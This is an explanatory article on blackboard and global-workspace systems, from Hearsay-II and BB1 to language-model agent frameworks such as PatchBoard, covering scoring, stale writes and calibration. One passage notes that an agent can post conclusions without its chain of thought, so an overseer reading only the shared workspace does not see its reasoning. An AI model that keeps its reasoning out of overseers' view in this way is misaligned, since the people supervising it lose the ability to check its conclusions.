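# Specialist modules competing for a shared workspace: how blackboard and global-workspace systems work and how they fail

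## The basic design and where it came from

Some AI systems consist of many specialised modules that work in parallel on different parts of a problem and communicate through a shared workspace. The workspace cannot hold everything the modules produce, so their contributions compete for a place in it, and every module can read the ones that win. Engineers have built systems around a shared workspace since the 1970s, at first to understand speech. In the 1980s psychologists adopted the arrangement as a model of conscious thought, called global workspace theory. Researchers now use it to organise teams of language models and to describe what happens inside a single model.

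Engineers copy the architecture, which does not depend on the claim about consciousness. A system can contain such a store, select what enters it by competition, and distribute the winners whether or not anything in the system is conscious.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose an online shop's server starts to fail at 14:05, and the company runs a diagnostic system with four modules. A log reader examines error messages, a resource monitor tracks memory use and open connections, a network monitor measures traffic, and a change tracker lists recent software releases and altered settings. All four run at the same time, and none has access to the others' data.

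Each module offers a bid, which is a contribution it proposes for the workspace. Each bid has a salience score, here a number between 0 and 1, that expresses how strongly it deserves the workspace at that moment. A component called the controller applies a selection rule to the scores to choose the winning bid. The simplest rule takes the highest score. The winning bid becomes an entry in the workspace, and the system broadcasts it to all four modules at once. One round of bidding, scoring, selection and broadcast is called a cycle.

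| Module | Bid in cycle 1 | Score | Bid in cycle 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reader | Requests time out while waiting for the database | 0.8 | The timeouts continue | 0.3 |
| Resource monitor | Memory use has risen to 85% | 0.6 | All 100 permitted database connections are open | 0.7 |
| Network monitor | Traffic is normal | 0.2 | The link to the database works | 0.5 |
| Change tracker | Eleven changes in the past day | 0.4 | The 14:02 release altered the code that closes database connections | 0.9 |

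The log reader wins the first cycle, so the workspace broadcasts its entry about the database to the other modules. The three losing bids are not broadcast. The change tracker's records already contained the decisive fact, but it was one of eleven changes and nothing distinguished it from the rest. The change tracker can now use the log reader's entry to search those records, and it wins the second cycle.

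In a third cycle, the log reader might bid that the first timeout came at 14:05, and the resource monitor might bid that the connections ran out in the same minute. Bids that support one another can form a coalition and compete as a unit. The resulting diagnosis is that a faulty release left connections open until none remained, which no module could have concluded from its own data alone.

A careful designer also stores each entry's provenance, a record of the module and evidence it came from. The engineer on duty needs that record before she undoes the release. She is the system's overseer, who checks what the system is doing and can intervene. A program could also fill this role.

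### Why designers accept a bottleneck

Connecting many modules through one small shared store takes far fewer channels than linking them directly. In a fully linked system, each of *n* modules connects to *n* − 1 others, and each channel serves two modules, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels. A shared store needs *n*, one for each module. The difference is small with four modules, which need 6 channels if linked directly and 4 if they share a store. With 20 modules, the numbers are 190 and 20, and adding another module takes 20 more channels with direct links but only one with a shared store.

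A channel is also useless unless both ends can interpret what passes through it. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who formulated global workspace theory, illustrates the problem in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988) with an auditorium full of experts. Each expert uses a technical jargon that the others may not fully understand, and a large blackboard at the front shows messages to the whole room. Only some of the experts can use a given message, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones, so the message has to be open to all of them. For example, a private line from the log reader to the change tracker would have helped only if a designer had foreseen that timeouts and releases belong together.

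Another reason for this design is easier maintenance. In *Pandemonium*, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge (1959) argued for parallel processing partly because a designer can modify a set of nearly independent modules more easily than a machine whose parts all interact directly. His other reason was that parallel processing is often the easier and more natural way to handle data.

The size of the store does not affect the number of channels, but limiting it reduces both reading and conflict. If 20 modules each post a bid in every cycle and read all the others' bids, the system performs 380 readings per cycle, compared with 19 if only a single winning bid is posted. Baars observes that messages competing for the blackboard will often contradict each other, and modules that act on contradictory messages will work against one another.

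The design is slow. Baars compares it to a committee or a legislature and concedes that no one would choose it for a simple, well-understood problem, or when action is urgent. He recommends it where separate sources of knowledge have to cooperate, where there is time to disagree, and where a mistake would do more harm than a quick makeshift answer would do good. His comparison leaves out a second drawback, which is that when the wrong module wins the competition, its message reaches every other module as fast as a correct one would.

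### Two lines of descent

In engineering, competition between modules came before the shared store. Selfridge presented Pandemonium, a design for a machine that recognises patterns, at a symposium in November 1958. It consists of simple processes, called demons, arranged in four levels. Data demons at the bottom hold the input and pass it on to computational demons, which perform calculations on it. Cognitive demons weigh the results, and each computes a "shriek". In a machine that reads handwriting, each cognitive demon might stand for one letter. The decision demon at the top "merely selects the loudest" shriek, in Selfridge's words.

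The shriek is a salience score and the decision demon applies a selection rule, so half of the cycle was in place by 1959. The other half was missing because results in the four-level scheme travel upwards, and there is no common store where the losing demons could read the winning result and try again.

The shared store came from blackboard systems. Nii's *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (1986) dates the first of them, the speech-understanding system Hearsay-II, to 1971 to 1976. Daniel Corkill's 1991 article in the trade magazine AI Expert uses an analogy much like Baars's to explain how they work. Human specialists sit beside a large blackboard and watch the solution develop. When one of them sees enough information there to contribute, she writes her contribution on the board. This may give another specialist the information he needs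 to contribute, and they continue until they have solved the problem.

Baars brought the idea into psychology and openly acknowledged its source. He presents the Hearsay work as an example of the architecture he means, and in the later recollection *Understanding MindBrain* he describes his role as having been "to marry" the engineers' idea to the evidence about consciousness, beginning with a chapter he wrote in 1983. Pandemonium's influence on him is harder to establish. A review of his theory on the website The Integrity Papers likens his competing modules to Selfridge's demons, but that is weak evidence that he borrowed from Selfridge. Baars (2002), in *The conscious access hypothesis*, instead traces the theory to the tradition of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. Newell co-authored one of the Hearsay papers that Baars had cited in 1988.

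Baars wanted to explain the observed contrast between conscious and unconscious processes. Conscious processes are slow, deal with one thing at a time and hold little. For example, people who glance once at a scatter of small unrelated objects can estimate their number only up to about four to six. Conscious contents are also consistent. A line drawing of a cube, for example, can flip between two readings in depth, but nobody sees a mixture of the two. Unconscious processes run in parallel, have enormous combined capacity and can contradict each other without trouble. Many parallel specialists sharing one small blackboard would show the same contrast, if the messages on the blackboard correspond to what is conscious and the specialists to what is not. In this model, the specialists themselves take up or ignore each message, without a central executive to assign the work.

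Baars called this a metaphor. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned it into a theory about neurons, the global neuronal workspace, which makes predictions about brain activity. In one experiment that Baars reports, Dehaene and colleagues flashed words and masked them with a second image so that viewers did not consciously see them. The masked words activated mainly the visual cortex, while the same words, when consciously seen, activated visual, parietal and frontal areas together, as a broadcast would require. In the neuronal version, information enters the workspace through ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying process that admits it fully or not at all. Anthropic says this version inspired much of its search for a workspace inside its Claude language models.

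### Blackboard and global workspace

Baars used the two names interchangeably, and many later writers have followed him. Both designs have a common store, but they ration different things.

In engineering, a blackboard is a shared workspace that holds explicit, structured partial solutions, which modules read and revise. Entries accumulate and many stay available at once, but modules have limited opportunities to act on them. *Blackboard systems*, a Cardiff University teaching page, gives the control system one job, which is to determine the order in which the modules operate on the entries. In a global workspace, all modules run all the time, but very few contents get into the shared store, and those are sent to every module.

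In the failing-server example, a blackboard could keep all four findings from the first cycle posted, perhaps under separate headings for symptoms and suspected causes. The controller would inspect them and give the next turn to whichever module looked most useful, and an engineer who arrived an hour later could read the whole history. In a global workspace, the finding about memory would disappear unless the resource monitor offered it again and won. The blackboard loses less information, but it depends on a controller good enough to pick the right module. In this case, the controller would have had to guess that a timeout was a matter for the change tracker. The global workspace avoids that guess by sending the winning finding to every module, but it discards most of what the modules produce.

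### Language models as modules

In the early systems, programmers wrote each module for its task. Many recent designs instead use large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. People can instruct these models in ordinary language, so one model can fill several specialist roles under different instructions.

A module of this kind is an agent when it can also act. It usually does this in a loop. The model produces a structured request, such as one to search a log file, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result. The model then continues from there. While working towards an answer, a model may also write text for itself, called its chain of thought. An agent can post its conclusion in the shared workspace without its chain of thought, so the other agents, and an overseer who reads only the workspace, don't see the reasoning.

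### A test for what counts as a workspace

Almost any shared store can count as a workspace if the description is loose enough. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, Rode and Bensemann, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes six markers that a system must satisfy together. An evaluator first decides what to include in the system, such as a language model alone or the same model with its tools and memory, and then rates each marker within that boundary. The preprint does not discuss shared folders or group chats, but its definitions make it fairly clear whether each would qualify.

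| Marker | What it requires | Shared folder | Group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Global availability | Several modules write to the store and several read it, for at least two different functions | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Concurrency | Modules read and contribute without a fixed chain in which each waits for the last | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Coordinated selection | In each cycle a rule admits one or a few candidates and holds back the rest | No, every file gets in | No, every message gets in |
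| 4. Limited capacity | A deliberate limit forces a choice by priority | No | No |
| 5. Persistence with controlled update | Entries last, and change through selective revision | Partly | Weakly |
| 6. Goal-modulated selection | The current goal shapes what enters and which action follows | No | No |

The markers depend heavily on the exclusions that Tait and colleagues attach to them. When two people save the same file to a folder, the folder keeps the later version, but this "last-write-wins" rule does not count as selection because it ignores quality. A full disk does not count as limited capacity, because the limit is an accident of the equipment and no policy decides what to keep. In the chat, new messages push old ones off the screen, but only by age, which the third and fourth markers both rule out. Scrolling back through a long history does not count as persistence.

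The chat would need a moderator to become a workspace. Once a minute, she would collect everyone's proposals, pin the one that best serves the repair of the server, and hide the others until the next round. She would replace the pinned message only when a better one came in. The software would be the same, but each of the six markers would now correspond to something in the chat. A classic blackboard falls between the unmoderated and moderated chats. Its controller provides a form of selection, but old entries remain available beside new ones, so it doesn't clearly meet the fourth marker. This is where it differs from a global workspace.

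Tait and colleagues applied the test to four families of language models (GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek). The bare models rated "partial" on the first three markers, "weak" on capacity and "absent" on the last two. When tools and memory were counted as part of the system, the last two ratings rose to "weak" or "partial". Five systems designed with global workspace theory in mind did much better, and one of them, CogniPair, rated "strong" on every marker. Tait and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that this is less impressive than it sounds, because the designers had built towards the criteria.

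The low marks for bare models also need a caution, because they rest on general knowledge of the architecture, without access to the models' internal workings. Later in 2026, researchers at Anthropic examined those workings in Claude and reported a structure that Dehaene and Naccache (2026) accept as an analogue of the global workspace, one that emerges in training.

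## How specialists read and write the shared store

Modules written by different people for different jobs can cooperate through a shared store only if each can find the others' entries and build on them. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system from Carnegie-Mellon University, set the pattern for doing this. It answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. In their tutorial on the design, *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*, Erman and Lesser give the vocabulary of its predecessor, Hearsay-I, as fewer than 100 words.

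Speech suits a blackboard because almost nothing in the signal is certain. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, trace the errors to two sources. Speakers vary and rooms are noisy, so the sound departs from the ideal form of the message, and the listener's rules for turning sounds into words are incomplete. Suppose the system cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" before the word "Bob", or "rings" from "brings" after it. It then has four candidate phrases, and the store has to hold all of them until other evidence favors one.

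### Levels, hypotheses and links

The designers divided the blackboard into levels, with measurements of the sound wave at the bottom, then sound segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases, and the database query at the top. Each entry is a hypothesis about part of the utterance. It has a label (such as the syllable ING or the word FLYING), a start and end time, and a credibility rating, which runs from 0 to 100 in the published example. Links connect each hypothesis to the ones that suggested it, so an engineer can trace a phrase down through its words and syllables to the sound. The links also let a change to one word reach every phrase that contains it.

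A credibility rating estimates how likely an entry is to be right. It differs from a salience score, which is used to choose which module should run next. Hearsay-II's scheduler makes that choice in a separate calculation that uses the ratings and other information.

Each module, which Erman and colleagues call a knowledge source, has a condition and an action. The condition describes when the module can contribute, and the action creates or changes hypotheses. The word module's condition is that a new syllable hypothesis appears, and its action is to look up words that contain the syllable and post the most plausible ones.

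Each module registers in advance the kinds of change that concern it, because repeatedly searching the whole blackboard for its condition would waste a lot of time. When a monitor program detects such a change, it queues the module's condition program with a pointer to the new entry. No module calls another by name or needs a record of which others exist. This made parts easy to replace. After September 1976, the team replaced the syllable and word modules with a single one that was faster and more accurate.

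### One question on the blackboard

Erman and colleagues follow the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through the system. It asks which papers in an earlier list are by these two authors, and it lasts 2.25 seconds.

The first module cuts the signal into segments and compares each with 98 templates of speech sounds. A second module groups the segments into syllable classes, and the word module then posts 90 word hypotheses. Only four are correct: ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN. The words ANY and FEIGENBAUM are not among the 90.

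The system recovers the missing words by working in the other direction, from grammar down to sound. A sequence module looks for words that could be adjacent in both time and grammar, and posts four rated fragments: ARE at the start of the question (97), AND FELDMAN at the end (90), EIGHT (85) and SHAW AND MARVIN (75). The first two are correct.

A prediction module then lists the 292 words that the grammar allows after ARE. A verification module compares each word with the sound and rejects 277. Of the remaining 15, the wrong word REDDY has the highest rating, 85, while the correct word ANY has only 65. The resulting phrases, ARE REDDY and ARE ANY, receive ratings of 91 and 86. The blackboard keeps both phrases, whereas a store that kept only the highest-rated reading of each stretch of sound would have lost the correct one.

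Work now moves to the end of the question. The grammar allows 100 words before AND FELDMAN. Of these, 24 remain after comparison with the sound, and FEIGENBAUM rates highest at 80. BY, which the word module has already posted on the blackboard, fits best before the longer phrase. ANY can come before BY and is also on the blackboard, because the verification module posted it while working from the start of the question. ANY also ends the phrase ARE ANY, so when the joining module attaches it, the module merges the two phrases into a complete sentence rated 85.

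The system then discards several dozen weaker hypotheses and tries some rivals, including ARE REDDY CITED BY. None produces a better sentence, so the system accepts the merged one and turns it into a database query. The two halves of the merged sentence came from opposite ends of the recording, and the system could combine them because both were in a store that every module could read.

### Accuracy, and a rival without a blackboard

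At the end of 1976 the team ran a small test of Hearsay-II on 23 sentences that were new to the system, all from one speaker. The system produced the wrong query for 9% of them, which is only two sentences. It got at least one word wrong in 19%, but some of those errors did not change the query.

The US defence research agency DARPA, which paid for the work, had asked in 1971 for a system that could handle many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words with less than 10% error in meaning. Hearsay-II came close to these goals, but a second Carnegie-Mellon system, HARPY, exceeded them without a blackboard. A program compiled HARPY's grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation rules in advance into a single network of 15,000 nodes, and HARPY recognised speech by finding the path through the network that best matched the sound. On the same task and test data, HARPY was faster and more accurate than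 Hearsay-II, with an error rate of 5%.

Erman and colleagues give three likely reasons why HARPY performed better. It could search more of the possibilities before discarding any, it had better rules for the sounds at word boundaries, and its developers had spent longer debugging it. They still expected more complex kinds of knowledge to be hard to fit into HARPY's single network. Compiling the network for the 1,011-word task had already taken 13 hours of computer time. The comparison supports using a blackboard to combine and exchange modules while a problem is poorly understood, but it does not show that a blackboard gives better answers once the problem is understood.

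### When two modules write at once

In the published design, Hearsay-II's scheduler carries out one action at a time, so two modules never write at the same moment. Modules that run in parallel lack this protection. One module may read an entry, and another may change that entry before the first writes its result. The first module's result is then based on outdated content, a problem called a stale read.

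Suppose the four modules from the failing-server example keep their diagnosis in one shared record. Version 7 of the record lists one finding, the timeouts. The resource monitor and the change tracker each have another finding to add.

| Step | Action | Findings in the record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resource monitor reads version 7 | Timeouts |
| 2 | Change tracker reads version 7 | Timeouts |
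| 3 | Resource monitor writes version 8 | Timeouts; all 100 connections open |
| 4 | Change tracker writes version 9 | Timeouts; 14:02 release altered the connection code |

The finding about the connections is lost because the change tracker replaced the whole record with a copy that never contained it. Neither module receives an error message, and version 9 looks normal to anyone who reads it.

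Users run into this fault in real systems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a report about Adk-python, a toolkit for building agents. The software failed to correctly combine updates from several agents that had run in parallel, so some contributions were missing from the final state.

A version check prevents the loss. Every write includes the number of the version it is based on, and the store accepts the write only if that version is still current. At step 4, the change tracker would submit a write based on version 7, and the store would reject it because the current version is 8. The change tracker would then read version 8, add its finding and submit again, and version 9 would contain all three findings. The store has to compare the versions and save the new record in one indivisible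 step. Otherwise, two writes could both pass the comparison before either was saved.

Modules have to repeat work when their writes conflict. If *n* modules read the same version and all try to write, only one succeeds in each round and the others have to start again. The *n* updates then take *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 attempts. Four modules need 10 attempts and 20 modules need 210, of which 190 fail. If each attempt were a call to a language model that used 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write), the failed attempts would use 570,000 tokens.

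When a module has to start over because another module wrote before it finished, slow modules need the most retries. Suppose other modules write at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and a module needs *T* seconds between reading and writing. The chance that no other module writes in that time is e^(−λ*T*), so the module needs e^(λ*T*) attempts on average. With one write every ten seconds, a module that takes one second needs about 1.1 attempts, one that takes 10 seconds needs about 2.7, and one that takes 30 seconds needs about 20. An ordinary program can usually repeat its work in a fraction of a second, but an agent that has to reason again may take half a minute each time.

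Designers can reduce conflicts by giving each field its own version number, or by letting modules add new entries instead of rewriting old ones, as Hearsay-II does with competing hypotheses. But separate version numbers can miss conflicts between fields. Suppose the record has one field for the suspected cause and another for the proposed repair. An agent reads that the cause is the 14:02 release and writes "undo the release" in the repair field. Meanwhile, the change tracker has replaced the suspected cause with a faulty database setting. The two writes touch different fields, so both pass, and the record now pairs the new cause with a repair for the old one. To prevent this, each write must include every value the agent relied on, even those in fields it does not change.

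### What free text loses

In many teams of language-model agents, the shared store has no fields and is simply a conversation, to which each agent adds messages in ordinary language. This is convenient because language models already read and write ordinary language, and an agent can express a doubt or an idea that nobody anticipated.

Free-text entries make the shared store harder to use and protect. The change tracker might write, "The 14:02 release could be behind this, although memory was high too." A typed entry with the same content would have separate fields for the suspected cause, the status (unverified), the author and the supporting evidence. A program could then list all the unverified causes, or reject an entry that cites no evidence. With the sentence, every reader has to work out whether the release is a guess or a conclusion, and two readers may disagree. A later module also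 can't change the status from "unverified" to "verified", because there is no status field. It can only add another message that contradicts the first.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchBoard* that a long dialogue also mixes facts about the task with discussion of the work and failed attempts at repair. An agent that reads the dialogue later may mistake an abandoned plan for the current one.

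Typed entries leave out any information the designer provided no field for. If the server record has room for only one suspected cause, an agent cannot report that two faults together produced the failure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A schema, the formal description of the fields and what each may contain, can block useful work if it is too sparse and fail to keep the agents' roles apart if it is too permissive.

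### Checks before an update is committed

PatchBoard, which Zhang and colleagues built, replaces the conversation with a structured record that agents can change only by proposing edits. At the start of a task, a language model called the Architect writes the schema, the agents' roles and the rules for when each agent runs. An ordinary program called the kernel then takes over as controller, and it alone can apply edits to the record.

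An agent's proposal names an operation, the exact field it concerns and the new value. The kernel commits the proposal, making it part of the shared record, only if it passes all of these checks:

1. The proposal is correctly written and contains only permitted operations. Agents can add and replace values, but deletion is off by default.
2. The agent has the right to change that field. An agent that collects evidence can add evidence, for example, but only the verifier can mark a claim as verified.
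3. The edit works on a temporary copy of the record. The proposal can include a test that a certain value is still what the agent read, and the edit fails if the value has changed.
4. The resulting record still fits the schema.
5. The change respects any further rules that the Architect set for the task.

The kernel logs each rejected proposal and the reason for its rejection, which the agent can receive the next time it runs. For each committed edit, the log records the edit, the agent's identity, the event that triggered the agent, and a digital fingerprint of what the agent had read. An engineer can therefore replay the record's history without rerunning the language models.

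The test in the third check is a version check for individual values. It could prevent the mismatched repair in the server example, but it protects only the values that an agent includes. Zhang and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence of how well it works. Their published main loop calls one agent at a time and selects what the agent will read just before the call, so other agents cannot write in between. None of the faults they deliberately introduced was a stale write.

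The kernel also controls reading. Each agent receives only the fields its role requires and short summaries of long lists. When the researchers removed this filtering, the success rate fell by about as much as when they removed the schema and structured edits. The smallest selection they tried, 1,000 characters, gave the best results.

The main test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on a dining table. Zhang and colleagues compared PatchBoard with two existing frameworks, Flock and LangGraph. Flock is based on a blackboard, and LangGraph organises agents as a graph of steps. All three were tested with the same language model and the same 630 task runs.

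| System | Tasks solved | Success rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 of 630 | 84.6% | 45,500 |
| Flock | 388 of 630 | 61.6% | 64,200 |
| LangGraph | 194 of 630 | 30.8% | 368,300 |

These differences are large, but they do not measure the effect of validation alone, because the three systems also divided the work differently among their agents and the researchers configured the two rivals themselves. Two simpler blackboards that the researchers ran on the same tasks, one plain and one with structured entries, are a better comparison. Both solved fewer tasks than PatchBoard, which suggests that a shared store and a fixed format do not explain the whole gain.

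The checks themselves use few tokens. In one run that the researchers analysed in detail, the schema and the selection of what to read accounted for 600 of 40,300 tokens. Repairs and retries took another 2,300, after the agent tried to put the apple on the table before walking over to it.

### Well formed and false

The researchers also deliberately introduced 200 faults of each type into each system and counted how often the bad content was accepted into the shared record.

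| Fault introduced | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed entry | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of value | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Write without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

The zeros are expected, because the kernel is designed to refuse exactly these writes. They show that it did so in 200 trials of each type. The structured blackboard's results are more informative. Its fixed format stopped most malformed entries, but only about half of the unauthorised writes and a third of the false claims.

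PatchBoard still accepted 43% of the false claims. In the server example, an entry might name the 14:02 release as the cause, cite the log reader's finding as evidence and come from an agent with permission to post causes. A program can confirm that the finding exists and that every field has the right type of value, but it can't determine from the format whether the finding supports the claim or whether the release contributed to the failure. Once the entry is in the store, other modules can build on it as if it were true.

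A second experiment supports this. Zhang and colleagues ran three systems on 240 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several pieces of evidence. All three were about equally accurate, but Flock, which lacks PatchBoard's checks, made the fewest unsupported claims. The researchers warn that a valid record can create false confidence, and they recommend human review where the consequences are serious.

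### How often these faults occur in practice

To study what goes wrong outside the laboratory, Rehman and colleagues collected 22,848 closed issues (problem reports and requests posted by users and developers) from 21 open-source projects. They kept the 944 that concerned the workings of multi-agent systems and sorted them by problem and, where possible, by cause.

Problems with memory and shared state made up 14.7% of the 944 issues, second only to problems with coordinating and running the agents, at 22.0%. The most common types were lost context (42 reports) and inconsistent state (36). In one report of inconsistent state, an agent often could not see items that the previous agent had stored. Communication problems made up only 2.6%, and about half of these were badly formatted messages.

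The proportions change somewhat when the issues are sorted by cause. Rehman and colleagues identified causes for 57.2% of the issues, 540 causes in all. Memory accounted for 11.1% of these causes and communication for 6.9%, so faulty communication often shows up as another kind of problem.

The study has no separate category for faults in passing parameters, the values one component hands to another. It spreads them across implementation, tool, integration and configuration problems, and gives no total. In the framework CrewAI, for example, a managing agent passed a structured value to a tool that expected plain text, and the type check rejected it. In another framework, Agno, switching on streamed output stopped a list of files from reaching the tools that needed it. Requiring the list to be present would have exposed that fault too.

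These percentages are shares of reported issues, not failure rates. Requests for new features make up 13.2% of the issues, and two projects supplied 28% of them. The selection probably also missed some relevant issues, because a language model filtered them first and the researchers checked only those it selected. In a trial on 500 issues, their counts imply that the model missed 20 of the 102 relevant ones.

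Silent faults are probably under-reported because a lost update leaves a record that looks complete, whereas a rejected value stops the program and gives the user something to report.

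## How contributions are scored

When several valid bids arrive in the same cycle, the system also needs a salience score for each one, because a valid format doesn't show how much a bid matters. Designers have produced these scores in very different ways.

### What a score should estimate

A salience score should estimate the value of giving a bid the workspace now. In its simplest form, the estimate is

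score = *p* × *G* − *C*

where *p* is the probability that the bid is right, *G* is the gain if it is right and the other modules can use it, and *C* is the cost of giving it the workspace. The cost includes the time the other modules spend reading the entry and any checks it sets off.

Suppose three modules in the failing-server example bid in the same cycle. The gain is the number of minutes a correct entry would cut from the outage, and the cost is also measured in minutes.

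| Bid | *p* | *G* | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 14:02 release caused the failure | 0.60 | 40 | 5 | 19.0 |
| All 100 database connections are open | 0.95 | 15 | 2 | 12.3 |
| The link to the database works | 0.99 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |

The bid about the release scores highest even though it is the most likely to be wrong. Ranking the bids by probability alone would reverse the order and broadcast a near-certain fact that helps almost none of the modules.

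The calculation so far assumes that a wrong entry wastes only the time it takes to read. But there is a 0.4 probability that the engineer will undo the release when it isn't the cause and lose 20 minutes. The expected loss is 8 minutes, which lowers the score from 19 to 11. A wrong report about the connections could waste 5 minutes, but the probability of that is only 0.05, so its score stays at about 12. The connections report should therefore go first, and the change tracker can check its hypothesis against that entry before it bids again.

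A contribution's usefulness also changes over time. The log reader's finding about the timeouts was very useful while no other module had it. Once the system has broadcast the finding, repeating it adds almost nothing, even though it is as likely to be right as before. The system therefore has to recalculate scores in every cycle.

Nobody knows *p*, *G* and *C* exactly in a real system. Most scoring methods estimate one or two of them and leave the rest to a programmer's judgement or to chance.

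### Priorities written by hand

Hearsay-II's scheduler rated actions that modules were waiting to carry out, before anyone knew what those actions would produce. Hayes-Roth and Lesser (1977), in *Focus of Attention in the Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*, gave it five principles:

- Competition: among alternatives for the same part of the problem, try the best one first.
- Validity: prefer modules that work from the most credible data.
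- Significance: prefer actions whose results would matter most, such as a new phrase rather than a new syllable.
- Efficiency: prefer modules that are reliable and cheap to run.
- Goal satisfaction: prefer actions likely to meet a current goal, such as filling a gap between two words.

Most of these correspond to parts of the formula. Credible data and a reliable module raise the probability of a correct result, significance and goal satisfaction raise the gain, and cheapness means a lower cost. Competition instead depends on comparing the candidates, so a mediocre reading of a stretch of speech is worth less when a better one is available.

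The principles can favor the wrong contribution. In the question about Feigenbaum and Feldman, validity alone would have led the system to pursue the false phrase ARE REDDY before the correct ARE ANY, because the false phrase had the higher rating. On a blackboard that mistake only wastes time, but in a global workspace it could keep the correct phrase from ever reaching the other modules.

A programmer also has to combine the five principles into one number, which means deciding how much weight to give, say, significance relative to efficiency. Weights that work for speech may not work for other tasks. Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, make a related criticism of Hearsay-II, which combined several ways of deciding what to do next but whose designers had to engineer each one separately for the task.

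### A scoring policy on its own blackboard

BB1, which Barbara Hayes-Roth developed at Stanford in the 1980s, makes the scoring policy part of the problem. It has two blackboards. One holds the partial solution, and the other holds a control plan, which is a set of current preferences for certain kinds of action. Some modules work on the solution and others work on the plan. BB1 repeats three steps:

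1. It carries out the chosen action, which changes one of the two blackboards.
2. It adds any newly triggered actions to the list of waiting ones and rates the whole list against the current plan.
3. It chooses the action with the highest rating.

If the action in step 1 changes the plan, the ratings in step 2 follow new criteria. The system can therefore revise its scoring policy while it runs, without a programmer's help.

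Johnson and Hayes-Roth demonstrate this with PROTEAN, a program built on BB1 that works out the three-dimensional shape of proteins. At cycle 27 of one run, PROTEAN was positioning helices, the coiled stretches of a protein. The action with the highest rating, 196, would have fitted helices 2 and 3 to each other. PROTEAN could not carry it out yet because helix 3 had no position relative to the reference helix, so it chose an action rated 92, which positioned helix 2.

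The blocked action's high rating triggered a control module, which posted a temporary preference for actions that would position helix 3. At cycle 30 PROTEAN chose such an action, which removed the obstacle. Another control module then deleted the preference, and the action that had scored 196 ran at cycle 34.

A fixed priority list handles such cases badly. Positioning helix 3 was useful mostly because of the action it made possible. BB1 could rate this preparatory step higher because it recorded the reason for that action's high rating as an entry that modules could read. The same record lets an overseer look up which preferences were active when the system made a choice.

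The flexibility takes up cycles. From cycle 28 to cycle 34, PROTEAN spent four cycles changing its plan and three working on the protein. Johnson and Hayes-Roth leave the overhead of control to a separate publication and say only that the evidence so far suggests the benefits outweigh it. The overhead matters more for language-model agents, since each extra control step could mean another call to a model.

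### Why confidence is a poor score

A designer using language-model agents can instead ask each agent to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to its bid. The simplest rule is to pick the bid with the highest confidence, which takes one line of code and no knowledge of the task.

Suppose module A reports a confidence of 0.95 on every bid and is right 60% of the time, while module B reports 0.70 and is right 80% of the time. Over 100 cycles in which both bid, the rule picks A every time, and the system broadcasts about 60 correct entries. Always picking B would have produced about 80. Improving B until it is right 95% of the time would not change the system's results if B still reported 0.70.

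Even a well-calibrated confidence score would estimate only *p*, and as the server example showed, ranking by *p* can differ widely from ranking by value. Self-reported confidence adds a second error, because a language model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing in that process ensures that answers given a confidence of 0.95 are right 95 times in 100.

### Calibration and the Brier score

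A module is calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right. Of the bids on which it reports 0.70, 70% should be correct. Neither module in the example is calibrated, since A is overconfident and B is underconfident.

If the system keeps a record of past bids, it can correct the numbers. It replaces A's 0.95 with the observed 0.60 and B's 0.70 with 0.80, so B now wins under the same rule. The correction needs a fair amount of data. After 10 bids, the standard error of A's observed success rate is about 15 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish 60% from 80%. After 100 bids, it is about 5 points.

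The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of such reports. For each bid, the system takes the reported confidence *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the bid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and calculates (*f* − *o*)². The Brier score is the average over all bids, and lower is better. For a module that always reports *f* and is right with probability *q*, the expected score is

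*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is the penalty for a report that differs from the true rate. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the report is accurate.

| Module | Reports | Is right | Brier score | Brier score if it reported its true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 60% | 0.3625 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.70 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

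A module that reported 0.5 for everything would score 0.25, so A's confident reports are worse than no information. Designers like to base rewards on this measure because the expected penalty is smallest when *f* equals *q*, so a module does best by reporting its true rate.

Calibration alone is not enough to choose between bids. Suppose a module is right 60% of the time and reports 0.60 on every bid. It is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which of its bids are more likely to be right. Another module with the same overall success rate might report 0.90 on half its bids and 0.30 on the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its reports distinguish its stronger bids from its weaker ones. Its Brier score is therefore 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the first module, where lower is better.

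### When nobody observes the outcome

All these corrections require someone to check whether the bids were right. This is hard in a workspace because usually only winning bids lead to actions with results anyone can check.

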